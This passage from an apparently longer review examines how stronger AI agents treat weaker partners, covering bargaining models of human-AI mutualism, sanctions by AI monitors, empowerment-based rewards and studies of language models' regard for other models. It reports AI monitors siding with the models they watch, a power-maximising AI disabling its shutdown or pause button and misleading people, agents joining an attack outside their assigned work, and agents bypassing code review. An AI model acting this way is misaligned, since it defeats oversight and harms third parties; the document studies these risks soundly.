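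A longer study, *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity in Individual Risk Perception* (Merhej, Santos and colleagues, 2022), compared the unequal population with one where everyone had the same wealth. The two collected similar totals, but the unequal one failed up to twice as often, and the poor agents bore the extra losses. In larger groups, the unequal population did better. As groups grew from 2 to 20 agents, the equal population's success rate fell from 85% to about 40%, while the unequal population, where almost every large group had a rich member, stayed near 50%.

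### A bargain that leaves the weaker side worse off

The most general argument about partners without leverage concerns humans and AI. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that as AI becomes more capable, the hope of some economists and heads of AI companies that humans and AI will keep needing each other, and so both keep benefiting, fails. The argument uses a mathematical model of bargaining, without any trained agents.

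The model has two baselines. The no-interaction baseline, or no-contact floor, is what each side gets if the two never interact, and the disagreement point is what each side gets if bargaining fails. In ordinary trade these are about the same, because either side can walk away. They differ if the stronger side can fight the weaker one or outbid it for land and energy. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point.

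In the model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI is fully productive only if humans get enough to keep supplying labour and infrastructure. Otherwise its output falls to a fraction θ, which measures its independence. An AI that doesn't care about humans will give up at most the share of output it gains from their cooperation, 1 − θ. Both sides can therefore gain only if

1 − θ > x,

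where x is the share humans need to be as well off as before AI, or the share they need to keep working if that is larger.

Suppose AI lets humans produce five times as much from the same resources, so they need only 20% of them. An AI that could produce 70% of its output alone would be willing to leave humans up to 30% of the resources, which is enough. If it could produce 90% alone, it would leave at most 10%, which is too little.

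Even when the condition holds, an AI with enough bargaining power will give humans only enough to keep them working, or their disagreement payoff if that is higher. Suppose humans need a tenth of the resources to keep working and would lose half of their earlier welfare in a conflict. On Mohseni's scale, they had 0.63 before AI, would have 0.32 after a conflict, and get 0.39 from the agreement. Like the target of extortion, they do better by accepting than by refusing, but they would have been better off if the two sides had never met.

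Once the AI needs nothing from humans, two protections remain in the model. Humans may be able to impose a cost on the AI, but as a fraction of the AI's output, this cost must exceed the share of resources they need. Otherwise, the AI must care about them. It maximises a weighted average of its own output and human welfare, and the weight on human welfare must be at least

κx/(κx + b),

where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources and b is human welfare before AI. With x = 0.2 and b = 0.63, the minimum weight is 0.24 for κ = 1, 0.76 for κ = 10 and 0.97 for κ = 100. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the weight approaches 1 if the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing. It need not do so if the AI's goals are limited.

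### Sanctions by others

An AI that cares about humans gives up resources to them, so AIs that care less may spread faster. Mohseni models a population in which AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Uncaring variants spread unless their expected sanction, which is the chance of detection times the share of resources they lose if detected, is at least the share that caring variants leave to humans. If caring AIs leave 20% and monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs, the monitors must take at least 40% of the resources of those they catch to stop the spread. A developer retiring a model and a customer leaving it also count as sanctions.

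Sanctions could protect a partner that has no power of its own, but the protection depends on who the monitors are. Suppose the monitors are AIs from the same population. If all of them were reliable, they would catch half of the uncaring variants and take 80% of the resources of those caught, so the expected sanction would be 40%. As more monitors become uncaring, the expected sanction falls. It reaches 20% when half the population no longer cares, and beyond that point the uncaring variants take over.

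Laws have a similar weakness in Mohseni's account. If humans can no longer enforce them, another AI must, and the outcome then depends on how much that AI cares. Promises from the stronger side are also hard to rely on, since that side may break them once its power has grown. Mohseni therefore recommends setting up binding commitments while humans can still halt the development of more independent AI.

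### Does leverage fall as capability grows?

Mohseni assumes that it does. Nothing in the model supports this assumption, because κ does not appear in the condition for mutual gain without care. As an AI becomes more capable, its output rises in the same proportion with or without human help, so only growing independence ends the gains from exchange.

In the experiments with learning agents, a more capable agent sometimes still depended on its partner. Shaper was far better than its naive partner at influencing how others learn, but it still needed that partner to score in the gridworld prisoner's dilemma. An agent's ability to harm others did not always match its general strength either, since an attacker that loses to amateurs could beat KataGo.

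Some weaker partners have lost their place once the stronger side could manage without them. Mohseni's examples include a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do their work, and the decline of horses and mules in the United States after tractors arrived. However, the economist Noah Smith argues that people may keep well-paid work even if AI is better at every task, because the amount of AI is limited. Mohseni replies that what humans add must be worth more than the resources they need. Competition between AIs for human partners could raise human pay, but only up to the value of what humans contribute.

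The weaker party must also be hard to replace. In Mohseni's model, if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, each gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI depends on the input. The students who resisted extortion and lost their place were in a similar position. Choosing partners can help cooperators avoid defectors, but according to *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, people also choose partners for their wealth and productivity, which a weak agent lacks.

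Another objection accepts that leverage will disappear but denies that this is dangerous. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people. Mohseni also attributes to Barnett the argument that an AI that doesn't need humans has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees in part, arguing that humans are worse off only if the AI wants the same resources they do. If it can get everything it wants without taking anything from them, they keep what they had.

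In the game Gathering, neither player needed the other, and the trained agents learned to fire at each other when apples were scarce but not when they were very plentiful. An agent that does not need its partner may therefore be harmless in a rich environment but become aggressive if resources run short, even with the same training method.

Harmlessness is also a low standard. In the El Farol bar game, the single Claude agent took nothing from the four Llamas, but it had no selfish reason to help them earn more.

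## Rewarding an agent for a weaker partner's welfare or options

Even when a weaker partner has nothing to withhold, a trainer can put the partner's interests into the stronger agent's reward. Training on the sum of both agents' rewards does this, but the trainer has to know what the partner wants. Agents trained this way also kept giving to partners that exploited them. Other methods reward the stronger agent for meeting the partner's needs or for keeping the partner's options open.

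An agent can observe a partner's need without learning to meet it. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), one simulated agent has food and its partner needs some. Each agent has a drive to keep its internal state near a healthy level. The agent with food never learned to share when it could only observe its partner's state, but it did learn when the partner's need also affected its own drive. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026) found the same with an agent of a different design.

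### Paying a helper for another agent's choices

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a helper that does not know the goal of its partner, the leader. The helper's reward is based on the leader's choice, meaning the range of situations the leader could soon reach. Having more options is useful for most goals, so increasing the leader's choice should usually help the leader. The two agents differ in what they can do. In one game, for example, only the helper can open a door that the leader needs to go through.

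The simplest measure, discrete choice, counts the states the leader could be in after n steps. Entropic choice also takes account of how likely each one is:

H = −Σ p(s′) · log₂ p(s′),

where p(s′) is the probability that the leader is in state s′ after n steps.

Suppose a corridor has five cells and a door between the third and the fourth. The leader starts in the third cell. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays, with equal probability, and walking into a closed door leaves it where it was. The table covers the next two steps.

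| Door | Cells the leader can reach | Entropic choice |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 3 | 1.35 bits |
| Open | 5 | 2.20 bits |

By either measure, the helper earns more by holding the door open, whatever the leader's goal is. But if the leader is in the first cell, it can reach three cells in two steps whether the door is open or not, so a helper that looks only two steps ahead gains no immediate reward from opening it.

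Franzmeyer and colleagues ran a similar test on a grid, where the door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. They first trained the leader to walk to an apple beyond the door, then fixed its policy and trained the helper. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later rewards learned to hold the door open, while the most short-sighted ones did not. A helper rewarded whenever the leader got the apple always succeeded.

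In a second grid, the apple lay in a dead end and the leader needed no help. Some helpers stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. These helpers counted the leader's options only a short way ahead, but gave a lot of weight to later rewards. In one step, a leader can reach five cells on open floor but only two in a dead end, the one it occupies and the one behind it. A helper rewarded for one-step options therefore gets more reward by keeping the leader in the open. Counting options further ahead solved the problem. An earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment, succeeded on both grids only when it looked exactly two steps ahead.

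For larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues mostly used immediate choice, which measures how evenly the leader spreads probability over its next actions. The table compares helpers rewarded for giving the leader more choice with helpers trained on the leader's reward.

| Game | The helper's task | Result for helpers paid for choice |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Stand on the other side of an apple so that the leader can pick it | About as good as helpers trained on the leader's reward |
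| Tag | Protect the leader from three chasers, in a team of three | Better, since the chasers caught the leader less often |
| Sharing resources | Divide three resources between two consumers with different tastes | About as good: 7–8% of attempts to consume failed, against 8% |

When a helper divided the resources at random, 34% of attempts failed. In Tag, the choice reward arrived at every step, while the leader's own reward arrived mainly when a chaser caught it. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the choice reward worked better because it was more frequent, so the result does not show that a helper does better without knowing the goal.

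In foraging and Tag, the researchers calculated the leader's choice directly from its policy, but a helper with an unfamiliar partner would have to estimate it from the partner's behaviour. A leader that knows exactly what to do puts nearly all its probability on one action, so its immediate choice is close to zero, while a confused leader may score highly. A helper could then get more reward by keeping its partner undecided. This did not happen in the games tested, where choice and success rose together. In foraging, for example, the leader's choice was 19% of the maximum with a random partner and 55% with a cooperative one, and its reward rose from 4% to 94%.

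### Helping one agent at another's expense

A related reward, empowerment, measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. Formally, it is the mutual information between the agent's actions A and the later state S′, which equals H(S′) − H(S′|A). A passenger in a randomly steered cart could end up in many places but has no empowerment, because nothing the passenger does affects where the cart goes.

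Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* to train a coding assistant on existing programs. They trained it to write a passage from each program, ending where the text became hard to predict. With a threshold of one bit, for example, the passage would be the longest one to which a language model assigned a probability above 50%. The assistant therefore learned to write the routine parts and leave the decisions to the programmer. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time and deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted.

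That study measured only the effect on the user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) examined the effect on others. They used small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goals, and boxes can block their way. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it, and neither reward took account of the bystander. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

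| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Whether more power made the assistant more harmful depended on its reward. Yang and colleagues think the assistant trained to infer goals froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the way. The other assistant estimated the user's options by assuming the bystander moved at random. This estimate already allowed for some interference, so the assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander.

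The percentages combine active harm with failure to help. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would never benefit the user. This counts as disempowerment only because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. The bystander was no worse off than with no assistant at all. Freezing the bystander leaves it worse off than it would be with either a random assistant or no assistant.

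Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less. They gave both parties equal weight and note that there is no obvious way to choose the weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what actions each could take.

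### Adding up human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a reward that covers everyone the AI affects. They define a person's power by how many goals the person could reach and how reliably. If V_g is the probability that a person who wanted goal g would achieve it, then, with the setting used in their experiment,

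X = Σ V_g² and power = log₂ X.

A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 1² + 1² = 2, or log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has X = 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives the AI a reason to make people's plans more reliable.

The AI combines people's X values by adding up 1/X for everyone, raising the total to a power slightly above 1, and negating the result. The table leaves out this exponent and assumes that each option is certain to work.

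| Person A's options | Person B's options | AI's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1,000 | −1.001 |
| 2 | 6 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.67 |

If both people start with two options, no gain for B can outweigh reducing A to one. The reward also rises whenever anyone gains an option. Unlike an inequity-averse reward, it never rises just because a better-off person loses something, so it gives the AI no reason to harm people for being better off.

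Heitzig and Potham tested the idea with one simulated human behind a locked door and a robot that could fetch the key. In all five training runs, the robot unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. The experiment had only one human, so it could not test how the robot would divide power between people.

Heitzig and Potham also analyzed how an AI that aims to increase total human power would act in several simple situations, and found some side effects. It might become more powerful than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can use. It might mislead people about how others will behave if their mistaken beliefs led to better results. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, and might disable its pause button if it considered itself very useful to people. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since the AI would cause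 them only to increase total human power. But the AI relies on its own estimate of that total, and they warn that flawed training could make its model of the world conveniently inaccurate. Disabling the pause button would also remove one of the few forms of leverage that people might have over a much stronger AI.

The AI would also offer fewer options to people who make more mistakes. With the settings above, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably a person picks the option they want, so it is about six for β = 2 and two for β = 1. Heitzig and Potham see this as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but an AI that underestimated someone's ability would restrict their choices unnecessarily.

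### How language models treat other models

Some language models already show apparent concern for other models without being specially rewarded for it. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) define "welfare regard" in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* as a tendency to consider others' welfare when acting, for the others' own sake and not because they are useful. They prompted five models in seven settings, most with realistic tools and files. The table describes the four main settings.

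| The model's role | Situation | What counts as regard |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | A subagent receives hostile comments on its code | Comforting it or reporting the reviewer |
| Coworker | The model's jobs fill a shared queue, so another agent cannot run its own | Giving up places in the queue |
| Peer | Another agent posts that it is struggling with a proof | Comforting it or offering help |
| Researcher | A user requests an experiment that might harm the model under study | Raising concerns, refusing or adding protections |

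In the first and last settings, the model has authority over the other agent. In the queue, it controls something the other agent needs.

Averaged across all seven settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed regard 38% of the time, compared with 27–32% for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3. (Cassel and colleagues work at Anthropic or in its fellows programme.) Behaviour varied widely between settings. Grok was the most willing to give up places in the queue but almost never comforted a subagent. Claude offered comfort more readily than practical help, and GPT did the opposite. Claude, Gemini and GPT together comforted a subagent 43% of the time but supported a struggling peer only 14% of the time, perhaps because a manager has more responsibility for a subagent.

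Claude's behaviour also depended on which model it thought its partner was. In another setting, it shared resources 51% of the time with a GPT-5.5 agent labelled as Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time with an Opus 4.8 agent labelled as GPT-5.5. It usually said it shared with agents labelled as Claude because doing so was efficient. In a separate test, it was much more likely to abandon its own task for a peer that expressed strong distress.

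Cassel and colleagues cannot tell whether concern for welfare caused any of this behavior. The models may have been following human norms or just being generally helpful. It is also uncertain whether models have any welfare to protect.

Cassel and colleagues also warn that welfare regard could make AI less safe. Developers sometimes use one model to monitor another, which fails if the monitor sides with the other model. A monitor that regarded surveillance, correction or shutdown as harmful might have a motive to protect the other model from them. Nobody has established that welfare regard has this effect in current models, but Cassel and colleagues point to a 2026 hacking incident in which roughly 700 AI agents joined an attack outside their assigned work. The evaluation group METR concluded that the agents had joined from "a general inclination to help their peers", though it is unclear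 whether they were concerned for one another's welfare.

### Help when turns run short

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested how much agents help each other when helping competes with their own work. They prompted two copies of a model to carry out separate tasks in a shared code repository. Each could edit only its own files and was supposed to ask a reviewer for any other change. When the reviewer became unavailable, one agent could not finish its task without a change to a file that the other agent owned and could edit. The helper had nothing to gain from making the change, because it needed nothing from the other agent. The researchers call this unreviewed help a favour.

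One experiment varied how many turns the helper had for each task to see what happened when helping required a sacrifice. It used one model, GPT-6-Luna, with 20 runs in each condition.

| Helper's turns per task | Tasks with a favour |
|---|---|
| 15 | 86% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 4, with an instruction to help when possible | 87% |

With four turns and no instruction, the helper still completed 98% of its own tasks. The last row shows that it could do a favour in four turns, so inability does not explain why favours dropped to zero. Helping apparently had low priority by default, and one instruction was enough to raise it.

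Each favour bypassed the review, so more favours are not necessarily better. Some tasks had an obvious solution that would break another team's service and a safe alternative. Across four models, 43.7% of the favours in these tasks caused harm that the helper could have avoided. As in the grid experiments with a bystander, helping one party hurt another whose interests the helper had not considered. Telling GPT-6-Luna which code had caused earlier failures reduced the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 20.7% without making favours less common.

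### Whether consideration carries over

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent to treat weaker artificial partners well and then tested whether it also treats new kinds of weak partner, much weaker ones, or people well. Franzmeyer and colleagues, for instance, tested their helpers with the same leaders they had trained with.

The closest evidence about people comes from McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*. They used self-play to train agents to play Coins, some with a target of equal shares and others selfish. They also made less skilled versions of both types by replacing half of their actions with random ones. In the first of three studies, which involved 101 of the 501 participants, people rated the agents with the equal-shares target as much warmer than the selfish ones and preferred them as partners. Of the two selfish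 agents, people preferred the less skilled one, which makes sense because a skilled selfish player takes more of its partner's coins.

The considerate behaviour therefore carried over to people well enough for them to notice it. However, the agents had trained with equals, and the researchers did not select weaker players as the human partners. An agent can also take only coins of its own colour without understanding its partner. Help that depends on what a weaker partner can do may be harder to transfer, as it was for the chess players built for Maia when their weak partner was a different program.

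Evidence about larger gaps is more discouraging. Cassel and colleagues asked Claude to design potentially harmful experiments on 66 open models of different sizes. Claude expressed more concern for larger models (rank correlation 0.86), and adding a model's capability to its size did not improve the prediction. When asked to make a false promise to a model with half a billion parameters, Claude reasoned that lying to it "isn't a meaningful ethical issue". Showing less concern for very small models may be reasonable if they are less likely to have experiences, and the results are weak evidence of how Claude would treat people. But they are a reason not to assume that an agent that treats slightly weaker partners well will also treat much weaker ones well.

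*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) notes that multi-agent reinforcement learning has paid little attention to how a much stronger agent treats weaker ones. It proposes a "Shepherd Test", modelled on how humans treat animals, but reports no experiment. In one suggested version, a household robot interacts with a limited cleaning robot, a faulty toy and a simulated pet, and is rewarded only for how well the household runs. To pass, an agent must score highly on using and controlling weaker agents and on protecting itself, while its care for them only has to fall within a certain range. Passing would therefore show that an agent dominates weaker ones with some care, not that it treats them well.

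To test this directly, a researcher could train an agent in Coins with slow partners, freeze it, and then pair it with much slower partners, with partners that have a different weakness, and with people using delayed controls. The researcher would compare the weaker player's score with what it would earn alongside a fully cooperative partner. A second agent, trained the same way but only with equally capable partners, would show whether training with weak partners had affected that score.
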